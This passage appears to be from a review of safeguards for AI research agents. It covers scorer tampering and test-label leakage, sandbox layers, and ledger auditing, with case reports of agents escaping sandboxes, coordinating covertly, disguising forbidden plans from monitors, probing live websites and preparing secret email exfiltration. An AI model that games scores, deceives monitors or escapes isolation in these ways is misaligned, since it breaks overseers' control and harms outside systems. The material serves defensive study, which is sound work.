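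This only partly relaxes the requirement that people fix the metric before the first run. The anchor and the rule for replacing judges can stay fixed, and agents compete under one standard within each epoch. If every estimate is within η of a judge's true accuracy on the anchor, a new judge can be at most 2η less accurate than the old one. If η is 3 percentage points, the new judge could still be 6 points less accurate.

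The guarantee doesn't extend beyond the anchor's cases to the new work that the judge has to grade. In paper writing, a reviewer produced by an ordinary search with a fixed standard accepted AI-generated papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues responded by collecting generated papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of generated papers and 32% of human ones, and was 80% accurate on the human papers.

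They describe this reviewer as equally strict on human and generated papers, but equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups are equally good, which nobody checked. The reward also counts rejecting any generated paper in the pool as correct, however good the paper is, so the reviewer may have learned to recognise the style of machine-written papers. The reviewer also seems to reject nearly 40% of the human papers that were originally accepted. This figure is implied by its acceptance rate and accuracy, given that half of the human papers had been accepted.

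Agents from this search wrote papers that a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the fixed-standard search. The 40.5% result took about five times as much computation, but with a similar amount the rate was still 38.8%. The gain doesn't depend on the one reviewer that came from the system itself, since the rates without it are 43.7% and 25.7%. However, the reviewers hardly agree with each other. One accepted 5% of the best agent's papers and another accepted 86%. The researchers showed no generated papers to human reviewers, so the higher rate may mean that the papers were better or just that they were more persuasive.

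Removing the system's own judge from the panel is a useful test for gaming, and it changes the result for mathematical proofs. With that judge included, the best agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, ahead of a hand-built system with 4.07. Without it, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08. The uncertainty is about 0.4 points, so this doesn't prove gaming, but the agent's apparent lead came entirely from that judge's scores. For papers, an equivalent test would have people review a sample from every epoch. Gaming would show up as a rise in the current judge's acceptance rate without a similar rise in the human reviewers' rate.

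The evidence is better in programming, where tests can check the outcome. Adding an evolving code reviewer to the search raised the share of held-out tasks solved from 75.0% to 82.1%. This suggests that a learned judge can guide a search well when a separate check determines whether the result counts.

### Registering the experiment before it runs

Kanke's rTaste study replaces part of the judgement with a test that the agent commits to in advance. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team. For each experiment, the agent had to register a hypothesis, a method, one statistic and a threshold before anything ran. It also had to state the probability that the statistic would pass the threshold.

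A separate model then wrote and ran the code. Afterwards, the harness deleted the submitted results and ran the evaluation again on a new machine, and only this second run counted. Of the 407 experiments with a value from both runs, 335 gave exactly the same value and 403 led to the same decision about the threshold. The rerun protects against invented results and leftover files, but it repeats any mistake in the code.

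Three models therefore audited each experiment. Each model had to list every departure from the registration before judging whether the experiment followed the plan, whether its evidence was valid and how valuable the experiment was. A majority vote settled the first two questions, and the median score settled the third. Of the 415 experiments, 194 passed as sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way the reviewing models considered non-obvious.

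To test the auditors, Kanke used another model to plant one defect in each of ten experiments. The auditors caught eight and raised no false alarms on the ten originals. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

Kanke measured how well the auditors agreed with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

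The correction for chance matters when most verdicts are the same. If two auditors each approve 90% of experiments, they will agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a κ of only 0.17. The three pairs of auditors reached a κ of 0.44 to 0.66 on validity, but only 0.09 to 0.32 on faithfulness to the plan, even though they had listed the departures from it. The two models that checked novelty reached 0.27. A majority vote makes such verdicts more stable, but there were no human verdicts to check the majority against.

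The study also shows the limits of splitting research into gradable parts. Whether a statistic passes its threshold can be graded exactly, but it was a poor guide to what was learned from an experiment. Reviewing models found the evidence informative in 50% of the sound experiments that missed their threshold, mostly because it counted against the hypothesis, and inconclusive in 20% of those that passed. In one case, four proposals tested the same idea and all produced supporting evidence, but the three that set the threshold at 5 percentage points passed and the one that set it at 8 failed.

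When ranking proposals, models also put the experiment listed first at the top 39% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. They chose non-obvious experiments that went beyond the paper as their top pick less often than random selection would. An agent trained to satisfy such judges would probably learn to propose safe, familiar experiments and list its favourite first.

Nobody trained the agents against the auditors in this study, so its results don't show how well the design resists gaming. If someone did, the first warning would be a rise in the share of experiments that pass easy thresholds but leave the question open, which was 20% here. A second engineer could also reimplement a sample of the experiments from their registrations alone. If the auditors had approved the original code but the new code gave different results, the agents would have learned to satisfy the auditors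 without doing the experiment properly.

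## Keeping the scoring code and test data out of the agent's reach

Even with a good metric or judge, a score can't be trusted if the agent can change the files used to compute it. Many machine-learning projects keep the training script, data, test labels and scoring program in one folder. This is convenient for people, who usually don't want to mislead themselves about their results. But an agent working in that folder could raise its score without improving the model, either by editing the scoring program or by using the test labels.

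### Two openings in one workspace

Suppose the classifier's true AUC is still 0.78. The agent can edit the scorer to report 0.83 whatever the classifier does. It can also leave the scorer alone and have the training script train the classifier on the test labels. The scorer then correctly measures 0.83 on the test set, but the classifier would do no better on new data than before.

The usual check is to recompute the score from untouched code and data, then compare this reference score with the reported one. This catches an edited scorer but not a model that has learned the test labels. When the reported score is 0.83 and the scorer has been edited, the reference score is 0.78, and the difference of 0.05 reveals the edit. If the model has learned the test labels instead, the reference score is also 0.83, and detecting the problem requires knowing which files the training script opened.

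*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) puts scorer flaws and hidden-data access in separate categories. The first covers scorers that an agent can modify, bypass or induce to credit an invalid result. The second applies only if there is evidence that the agent read the hidden data used for grading. Running the evaluator that comes with the task and reading its visible scores doesn't count, because that is ordinary tuning.

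### Four access rules

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measures what happens when only one of the openings is closed. Its three tasks are predicting credit risk from tables, classifying small images, and deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each episode starts with a fresh copy of the workspace. The agent proposes edits, and a runner applies them, trains the model, evaluates it and logs which script opened which file.

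The episodes ran under four access rules. The first leaves everything open. The second locks the scorer. The agent can still edit the copy in its workspace, but the runner computes the score with a clean copy from outside the workspace. The third leaves the scorer open, but the runner blocks the training script from opening test files. The fourth combines both defences.

Atinafu and Cohen first ran scripted attacks that tried to alter the scorer and to read the test data. There were 120 episodes for each rule and each of two language models, with the same outcome for both models:

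| Access rule | Altering the scorer succeeded | Reading test data succeeded | At least one succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All open | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scorer locked | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Test data denied | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Both defences | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With either defence alone, the attacks' overall success rate was still 100%. With both, the 95% confidence interval was 0 to 3%. Every rate in the table is exactly 0 or 100%, which suggests that the 120 episodes mostly repeated the same few attacks. The episodes show that the two defences together reliably stop these attacks, but the 3% upper bound doesn't cover a different attack, which could still succeed every time.

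Atinafu and Cohen name some attacks their design doesn't cover, such as escapes through the operating system. Their file log works inside the process it monitors and can miss files that other programs open. The block on test data probably has the same gap, because it uses the same mechanism.

They also ran episodes in which the agent changed nothing, and their detectors raised no false alarms. However, with everything open, the reported score still differed from the reference score in 7 of 120 of these episodes with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to look more closely, but Atinafu and Cohen label it inconclusive unless there is other evidence of tampering, such as a changed scorer file.

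### Agents without a script

In a further trial, the language models received an ordinary request to improve the metric, with no suggestion of tampering. Each model ran 240 episodes under each rule. The agents tried to alter the scorer in half of the episodes and never tried to read the test data, so locking the scorer reduced the observed rate of compromise from 50% to zero, and blocking the test data made no difference.

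Neither figure is strong evidence about the agents that laboratories use for research. The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a version of Qwen with 7 billion, both tiny by current standards. Any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, so some attempts may have been mistakes about which file to improve. But not all the edits were harmless, since reported scores tended to exceed the reference scores when the scorer was open.

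The figure of one half is also suspicious because it combines equal numbers of episodes from two types of agent and is the same for both language models. If one type always edited the scorer and the other never did, the rate would be exactly 50%. Adding a third type could then have moved it to 33% or 67%, so the rate would mostly reflect the choice of agents. Separate rates for the two types would show whether this happened.

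The absence of attempts to read test data is even less reassuring, because Chen, Lau and colleagues found that stronger agents exploited exposed labels in 30% of runs. When agents exploited the labels, they first did so in round 10 on average for OpenAI's models and round 12 for Anthropic's, so a short trial can easily miss it. Projects should block access to the test data even if their agents have never tried to read it.

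Using both defences added about 2% to the median running time when the agent changed nothing. With active agents, the two rules that lock the scorer added 25 to 31%, which Atinafu and Cohen attribute to extra checks and more rounds of trusted scoring. At that rate, a night that used to fit 100 experiments would fit 76 to 80. The percentage should be lower when training takes hours, because scoring takes about the same time regardless of how long the model trained. Even a 31% increase seems acceptable if the results would otherwise be unreliable.

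### Submitting an artefact instead of a score

Locks inside a shared workspace have to anticipate how an agent might get around them. It is simpler to keep the scorer and test data out of the workspace altogether. The agent then submits an artefact, such as a trained model or a program, and never a score. A strict version works like this:

1. The harness copies the artefact out of the workspace, so that later edits can't affect it.
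2. It checks that the artefact comes from approved code.
3. It runs the artefact in a closed environment, where the artefact receives the test inputs but not the answers.
4. It accepts output only in a fixed format and up to a fixed size.
5. A separate process loads the frozen scorer, compares the output with the correct answers and computes the metric.
6. The agent receives a limited answer, such as one overall figure.

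Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, use most of these steps in a system for very long searches. In one task, agents rewrite a program to use fewer processor cycles, and they can edit only one file. The harness runs the result without network access, and a separate trusted process checks it on several inputs and counts the cycles itself. The agents' instructions include the rule that "candidate output is never a score". The final check includes new inputs that the agents can't predict, so a program can't pass by storing the expected answers.

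This task also shows why the size of a gain is a poor test of whether it is real. The starting program needs 147,734 cycles, and one set of continued searches reached an average of 1,170, a 126-fold improvement. Sakana AI's hundredfold speed-ups were similar in size but turned out to be errors. The cycle counts here are more credible because the agents had no part in measuring them.

In Chen and colleagues' August 2026 study of ten alignment failures, the artefact is a trained model. The agent puts the model's weights in an agreed place and waits for the evaluator to score them. Only the evaluator can read the held-out data, because the files belong to a separate user account and the research process runs under another account that lacks permission to open them. This restriction is stronger than the block in *RewardHackingAgents*, because the operating system applies it to every program the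 agent starts.

The evaluator returns the overall score, the closed fraction for each hill-climbing benchmark and a verdict on capability. It never returns test questions or individual answers, but summary scores still leak some information when an agent can request many of them.

What an agent submits affects how much it can do with those scores. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the agents submitted predictions, so they needed the test questions in their sandboxes. Both running the code and extracting labels from the scores depended on having those questions. Both are much harder when the agent submits a model instead, because it never sees the questions and can't easily change the model's answer to one unseen question without changing its other answers.

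But file permissions can't hide data that is already public. Chen and colleagues built their tests from public benchmarks, and the agents could look up the benchmarks used for hill-climbing on the web. An agent could probably have found many questions similar to those in the tests, or even some of the same questions. Isolation hid which questions the evaluator used, but the rule against training on benchmark data depended on people or programs inspecting the agent's code.

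Other systems use parts of this design. *CORAL* (2026), in which several agents search for better programs in parallel, moves the grading code to a private directory at the start of a run. *RSI-Forge* (2026), which turns research papers into tasks for agents, loads the test data into memory and deletes the copy on disk before any submitted code runs. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, puts the grading rubric in the agent's container only after the agent has finished. Its harness also stops any processes the agent left running, since these could interfere with the grading.

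### Approval tied to the exact code

A method can break the rules of a study even if its score is correct, and recomputing the score wouldn't reveal the violation. For example, an agent could have a much stronger model write the training data and then present the gain as the result of a new training method.

Chen and colleagues therefore have a monitor, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, read the code of each method before training. It approves a method only if the method uses no benchmark data, no training data from the agent itself or a frontier model, and no data generated by a larger model. The agent also has to describe the method in a short paper without results. Another monitor compares this paper with the code and rejects the method if they differ in any important way.

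Approval covers only the exact code that the monitors read. If the agent edits anything, it has to request approval again, and the evaluator won't score a method without approval. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a harmless version and run a different one.

A common way to enforce such a rule is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint. The monitor approves a fingerprint, and before scoring, the evaluator recomputes the file's fingerprint and checks that the two match. *sudo L7* protects the grader in the same way, by requiring its hash to match that of the official release.

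A fingerprint of the code doesn't cover everything that affects the result. If the program downloads a dataset when it runs, someone can change the dataset without changing the code. If the evaluator scores trained weights, it must also verify that the approved code produced them. The safest way to ensure this is for the harness to run the training itself.

The monitor can also make mistakes. In 10 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed after the runs, the agent tried to get training data that copied a benchmark's format past the monitor. In 8 cases, some of which may be among those 10, the agent disguised a forbidden plan. These figures leave out any cheating that the later review also missed, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

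### Flaws in the scorer itself

Locking the scoring code also preserves any mistakes in it. The reference score can't reveal them because the same code produces it. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents search for better programs, and it documents several such mistakes in benchmarks adapted from earlier work.

One task is to remove noise from a signal. The scorer never checked the length of the output, so a program that returned only two values scored 0.926. The true signal, the best possible answer, scores 0.727. Requiring the right length fixed only part of the problem, because the metric rewards smoothness and an overly smooth signal can still score higher than the true one. The developers left the metric unchanged to keep their results comparable with earlier ones, so a higher score on this task may not indicate a better method.

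Another task is to reorder the rows of a table so that a language model can reuse as much of its earlier computation as possible. The scorer didn't check that the output contained the original rows. A program that discarded the table and returned the same row repeatedly scored 0.994, while the best legitimate solution scored 0.737. The fix for both tasks is to check that an output is complete and valid before scoring it.

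Some scoring errors are unrelated to the agent's method. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) points out that grading often starts only when an agent ends its session in a particular way. If the software around the agent ends sessions differently, the grader may never run, and the benchmark usually records the missing grade as a failure. The agent then gets a low but plausible score that nobody has a reason to investigate. Recording "not graded" separately from "failed" would make this error visible.

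### Artefacts built to mislead the scorer

When a submitted program runs, it can have access that the agent itself lacks. In several of the original benchmarks that *AgentDiscover* examines, the program ran in the same process as the scorer and could interfere with the calculation. One program received a score of 200 million on the signal task, which is obviously wrong, but the same weakness could just as easily produce a believable 0.75. The developers now run submitted code in a separate process from the scorer and accept only the proposed solution, in a restricted format.

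Test data can leak in the same way. In a load-balancing task, programs had to distribute work without knowing the next workload. The agent's sandbox blocked access to future workloads, but the program the agent submitted could read them when the evaluator ran it. Reading them raised the balance score from 0.25 to 0.44, and a filter that searched the code for forbidden words didn't prevent it.

The agents also exploited the harness's feedback. The harness returned whatever a program printed, and the workloads were the same in every evaluation, so later programs could reuse what earlier ones had revealed. In the strongest run, the score rose from 0.153 for the best legitimate program to 0.201, which looks like ordinary progress. Submitted programs now receive only public inputs, and the agents no longer see the programs' printed output or error messages.

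This makes honest work harder, because an agent needs some information to repair a program that crashes. As a compromise, the harness can choose from a short list of messages, such as "ran out of time" or "wrong output format". These help with debugging but leave the program little room to send data back.

If the scorer is a language model, an agent can also hide instructions for it in the submitted work. *sudo L7* marks test output as evidence so that the grader doesn't confuse it with the grading prompt, and the grader ignores any instruction files the agent left behind. The final grade comes from the grader's output, not from a file that the agent could have written. Marking the output probably reduces the risk without removing it, since language models don't always separate instructions from data.

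The hardest artefacts to catch are those that don't tamper with the scorer but do better on the test than on the task it is meant to measure. When the artefact is a program, its code can be checked for this. *RSI-Forge* uses a judge model to examine submitted code and gives a score of zero for any violation of the task's rules, however well the program performs. This kind of review doesn't work on a trained model's weights. A model that has learned to recognise the format of a safety benchmark will pass every check on the scorer and the data, and only a different kind of test is likely to expose it.

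## Isolating runs from the network, from other systems and from each other

Locked scorers and hidden labels protect particular files, but an agent with a network connection may find the answers elsewhere. Isolation limits everything a run can reach. It is meant to protect outside systems, which an agent may break into if it expects to find something useful there, and to protect the score from answers the agent could look up. It also keeps parallel runs independent, so that people can count their results as separate evidence.

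Independence is easy to overlook because nothing visibly breaks when it fails. Suppose five agents all report that the same change raises the classifier's AUC by 0.05. If the errors in any two of their measurements have correlation ρ, then the average of *n* runs is only as precise as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of runs = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

When the correlation ρ between runs is 0, five runs count as five independent runs. If the agents copied parts of one another's code and ρ is 0.5, the five runs count as 5 / 3, or about 1.7. More runs hardly help, since at this correlation even a thousand count as fewer than two.

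### What each layer stops

Engineers build a sandbox from several layers. Some evidence on how well these layers work comes from an incident in July 2026, when agents in a security evaluation at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

File permissions block a run's access to test labels and other runs' results, and a fresh workspace for each run removes anything the previous run left behind. However, an agent can get around the permissions if it controls a program with more rights than the agent has.

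Sandboxes also restrict processes (running programs) so that one run can't interfere with another's programs and each program has only the rights it needs. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent's browser ran with full administrator rights. The agent discovered this and used those rights to change a value it couldn't edit through the task's interface. It received a reward, which may have taught the model to look for such openings again.

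A container bundles a run's files and processes so that the run seems to have a computer to itself. But all containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so escaping from it usually requires a flaw in the program that simulates the hardware, which is much smaller than a kernel. However, a virtual machine needs more memory and starts more slowly than a container. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine surrounding their sandbox. OpenAI now requires sandboxes based on virtual machines for all high-risk code that its models write. Neither containers nor virtual machines limit what a run can do over a connection that people have left open.

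Network rules determine which addresses a run can contact. Blocking all addresses except a short list is safest, because nobody can name every address an agent should avoid. After one of the two agents took over its virtual machine, it tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network rules still blocked the connection. The agent then got online through an internal service that the rules allowed.

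Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, determine what a run may do at the addresses it can reach. If each run has its own short-lived key, a misused key does less damage and can be traced to the run responsible. OpenAI had given many runs the same key to its package service, which supplies the software that agents install. In June, agents used this key and a flaw in the service to gain administrator rights. Separate keys don't stop a run from using credentials that other people have carelessly published. In July, the agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset.

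Shared services can defeat the other layers of isolation. For example, a sandbox without internet access may be able to request packages from an internal service that downloads whatever it doesn't already have. If an agent can influence what the service downloads, the sandbox has indirect internet access. The service can also connect runs that have no direct link, because one run may leave traces that another can see. People therefore have to check what each permitted service can reach and what it stores. A read-only collection of packages, filled before the run and with no network connection, avoids both problems.

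Limits on computing power and time restrict how much an agent can do after the other layers fail. OpenAI found that the longer its agents were allowed to work, the more likely they were to probe their sandboxes and join the July activity. But time limits don't help if a run can leave behind something that later runs can use. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator rights.

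### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could attack software: GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. In the ExploitGym benchmark, an agent has to break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the models' full ability.

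METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from messages and transcripts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, all meant to work separately. Some noticed traces of other agents in the package service, and on 8 July one began using the service as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model powered about 95% of the agents involved.

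Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the specified vulnerability. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

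Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Much of their joint work went into deceiving this check. They turned to Hugging Face hoping to find other runs of the benchmark that would reveal how the scorer worked. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could simply have submitted the flags they had computed.

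OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on a search for solutions. METR's explanation seems more convincing, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. But the evidence about motives is weaker than the message count, which comes from the package service's stored entries and depends less on interpreting transcripts. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them too long to read in full. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse the transcripts, and say they can't rule out that it misled them.

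Isolation failed at all three of its purposes. It did not protect outside systems from the agents, which ran their own code on 41 of the worker systems that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, although OpenAI reports no effect on customer data.

The score was no safer, because the agents could produce valid flags without solving the tasks. The possibility of a check deterred them, but no such check existed.

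The runs weren't independent either. METR found that nine of the 30 agents it sampled had worked on assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. An agent in such a run may therefore have failed a task it was capable of, or passed one it couldn't have done alone. Since nobody can estimate ρ for runs like these, discarding their scores is safer than trying to correct them.

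### When people noticed

OpenAI's report shows that people saw parts of the problem well before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first request for help in the package service | OpenAI reports no response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | Around this time, an internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access |
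| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the service | An alert led responders to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it didn't have to stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and withdrew the shared key |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI had resumed the evaluations the day before |
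| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack and stop the evaluation |

Monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and the responders identified the message board, but nobody used the information to stop the run. A week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how significant the messages were. The repair removed the flaws that agents had used so far, but agents could still use the service and found a new flaw within days.

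Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, based on an earlier OpenAI talk, reports that staff realised something was wrong only after the service crashed in July. The later technical report dates the first observation to late May. The failure therefore looks less like a lack of monitoring than a lack of communication between those who saw the warnings and those who could act on them.

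The early leaks also affected the research model, which was in training while the message board and internet access existed. OpenAI found that the model's sharing of unintended data with other agents rose sharply during one training run. Fixing a sandbox doesn't remove behavior that a model has already learned in it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

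OpenAI has since removed the package service from these environments and put high-risk runs behind two layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the larger computing cluster. If each layer failed 1% of the time and the failures were independent, both would fail at once only 0.01% of the time. The failures would not be independent if both layers permitted the same service, because one flaw in that service could bypass both. OpenAI is therefore also isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services.

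### Other failures in 2026

In several other incidents, people had left a way out, so the agents didn't have to break through the isolation. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, written by an employee of a security company, draws this distinction and argues that instructions can't make up for weak infrastructure.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. Each prompt included the claim that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but still treated it as part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had the same name.

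One outside partner had built all four exercises. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* links the Israeli company Irregular to tests behind incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed a configuration error and said the company had fixed it the same day. He has an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but Anthropic also believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. However, Anthropic no longer regards them as mainly operational failures, because its models discounted strong evidence that they were on the real internet.

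The earliest of the four incidents happened in January but wasn't discovered until August. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from runs that it thought might have had internet access, and the January run wasn't among them. A simple test before each run would probably have exposed the error sooner. In this test, a program in the sandbox tries to contact an outside address, and the harness cancels the run if the program succeeds.

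*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Understanding AI describes a case from the institute's testing in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project, and the project's owner noticed and rejected it. The test environment evidently let the agent post to a public site, so the last safeguard was a person outside the experiment. Research agents often need to read public code but rarely need to publish any, so many projects could block publishing without much loss.

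An experiment in October shows why blocking network routes one at a time is dangerous. The research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to nonexistent problems from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and repeatedly told them never to give up. According to the Russian news report *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* on andreyex.ru, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for confidential data on 20 October. The researchers then moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents recognised the copy and reconnected to the real site. When the researchers blocked direct access, agents tried other routes. Allowing access only to the local copy from the start would have been safer. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this independently.

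Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control': Stuart Russell's warning about AI agents rings true* describes a case, disclosed by OpenAI on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. If an agent's credentials allow it to send email, network rules may not prevent such a leak, because the message would travel over a permitted connection. An agent that only does research can work without an email account.

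### What isolation costs research

Strict isolation is a hard choice because research agents need software packages from outside and often look up papers. OpenAI's package service was a compromise, meant to supply software without giving each container direct access to public sites.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on how much outside access helps. They repeated their search for ways to reduce sycophancy, removing one part of the system at a time. Without internet access, the agents did not do detectably worse. Without the initial literature review, the best method closed 20.7% of the gap on the benchmarks instead of 29.4%. Without the forum where agents read one another's results, the figure was 17.1% instead of 23.3%.

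Each condition was a single run, so these differences may be due to chance. The complete system has two scores in these comparisons, 29.4% and 23.3%, which differ by about as much as the scores with and without the forum. A modest benefit from internet access could easily have gone unnoticed.

The result is still plausible. In the standard version, four separate agents search the web and compile a survey before the research agents start. The researchers removed only one part at a time, so the agents without internet access presumably still had this survey, and they could also draw on what their model had learned in training. For many projects, a good compromise would be to collect the literature and packages first and then run the experiments offline. An agent that later needs another package can request it, and a person or a separate service can check the request. These checks cause delays,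 but the overnight classifier experiment would need only a few standard packages, which people could install in advance.

Isolating agents from each other also has a drawback, if the forum's apparent benefit is real. Agents can share ideas during the search as long as nobody counts their results as independent. To confirm the winning method, the harness can then start several new runs without access to the forum or to each other. An official forum is also useful because people can read it. OpenAI suspects that its agents improvised their own channels partly because their training had rewarded collaboration through an official tool.

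Blocking access that a task requires can also lead agents to try to get around the restriction. OpenAI traces the first known message between agents to a training task that depended on a file they couldn't download. An earlier agent, asked to complete a spreadsheet from online documents it couldn't open, tried to bypass the restriction and failed. People should therefore check that every task can be solved inside the sandbox and give agents an accepted way to report any that can't. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks but, at its scale, can't easily guarantee that none remain.

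For evaluations of hacking ability, Lahav and the AI Security Institute argue that the best test of some models may involve controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet, because a fully offline test could underestimate what a model can do to real systems. This argument is reasonable for some security tests, but it doesn't apply to an agent tuning a training script.

### Rating a sandbox against a claim

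Nobody can say whether a sandbox is good enough without saying what it is supposed to show. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a framework that rates the evidence from a sandbox against a specific claim. They treat the sandbox as a whole experiment with eight parts:

*S* = (*U*, *E*, *B*, *C*, *M*, *I*, *A*, *R*)

For the classifier, *U* is the agent being tested and *E* is its working environment, including the data and tools. *B* is the boundary, and *C* covers the conditions that people can vary, such as random seeds. *M* is monitoring, and *I* covers ways to intervene, such as stopping a run. *A* is the evidence left afterwards, such as logs and software versions. *R* is the remaining risk, which would include an untested package service.

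At OpenAI, the boundary failed in May, when agents reached the internet. On 27 June the monitoring worked but the people in charge didn't intervene, and a stronger container would not have changed that.

The framework has fifteen dimensions for rating evidence, and each claim requires only some of them. Singh and colleagues then apply a weakest-link rule, which can be written as:

support for a claim ≤ lowest rating among the dimensions it requires

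Suppose people rate the evidence from 0 to 3, giving 3 for the network boundary, 3 for the monitoring and 1 for the separation between runs. The claim that no run reached the internet requires only the boundary and the monitoring, so its rating can be as high as 3. The claim that five runs independently confirmed the gain also requires separation, so its rating can't exceed 1. Averaging the three ratings would give 2.3 and hide the weak evidence for separation.

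Missing records can limit a claim in the same way. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, a robot's force measurements are complete but the calibration file is missing, so the measurements can't support a claim about safe contact. They also describe the limits of different test environments when used alone. A benchmark allows fair comparisons on a narrow task but doesn't measure behaviour outside it. A cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, can show how an attack unfolds but can't establish that a system is safe to deploy.

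Singh and colleagues illustrate the framework with four worked examples, from self-driving cars to tool-using agents. The rule is useful because it stops people from making up for one missing kind of evidence with more of another. But it can't detect a wrong rating. Before May, OpenAI might well have rated its network boundary highly, since the containers had no direct internet access and nobody there knew of the flaws in the package service. Teams also have to judge which dimensions to require, and a team that forgets to require separation between runs will get a high rating for a claim that its experiment doesn't support.

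## What the log must record, and what auditors find in it

Isolation protects a score from outside influence but doesn't record how the agent reached it. A ledger, which is an append-only log, can provide that record by keeping one entry for every attempt, including failed ones. Wong built a harness that keeps such a ledger and used it on six machine-learning tasks.

### Five requirements

Wong sets out five requirements for an experiment that others can audit, and presents them as a minimum rather than a complete list. The last column applies them to the classifier whose AUC rose by 0.05:

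| Requirement | Meaning | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded edits | The agent can't change protected data, benchmark or evaluation files | The agent splits the data differently and the AUC rises |
| Complete attempt accounting | Every attempt gets a record, including crashes and invalid proposals | The best of 300 runs looks like the only run |
| Independent decisions | Fixed rules in the harness determine whether a change stays | The agent keeps a change it likes despite a lower AUC |
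| Linked evidence | Each record points to the change, the settings, the run, the score and the decision | Nobody can trace the 0.83 to the code that produced it |
| Recomputable totals | Anyone can recompute the summary figures from the ledger without training again | Readers have to take the failure rate on trust |

Common tools meet only some of these requirements. Experiment trackers such as MLflow record a run only once it exists, so they have no record of a proposal that failed before its run started. AIDE, an agent that searches for better machine-learning programs, saves its whole journal after every step, so a crash loses only the step in progress. But each save overwrites the last one, and the same process runs the search, evaluates the results and writes the journal.

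### One trial from proposal to record

In Wong's system, a language model proposes changes and a separate worker program applies them and runs the training. The harness does everything else. In the main case study, the model has to separate real signals from noise in a detector's output, and one trial goes like this:

1. The harness writes a marker file to show that a trial is open.
2. The language model proposes one change to the training script, with a reason and the effect it expects.
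3. The harness checks which files the change touches. If it touches anything except the training script, the harness rejects it before any training starts.
4. The worker trains the classifier.
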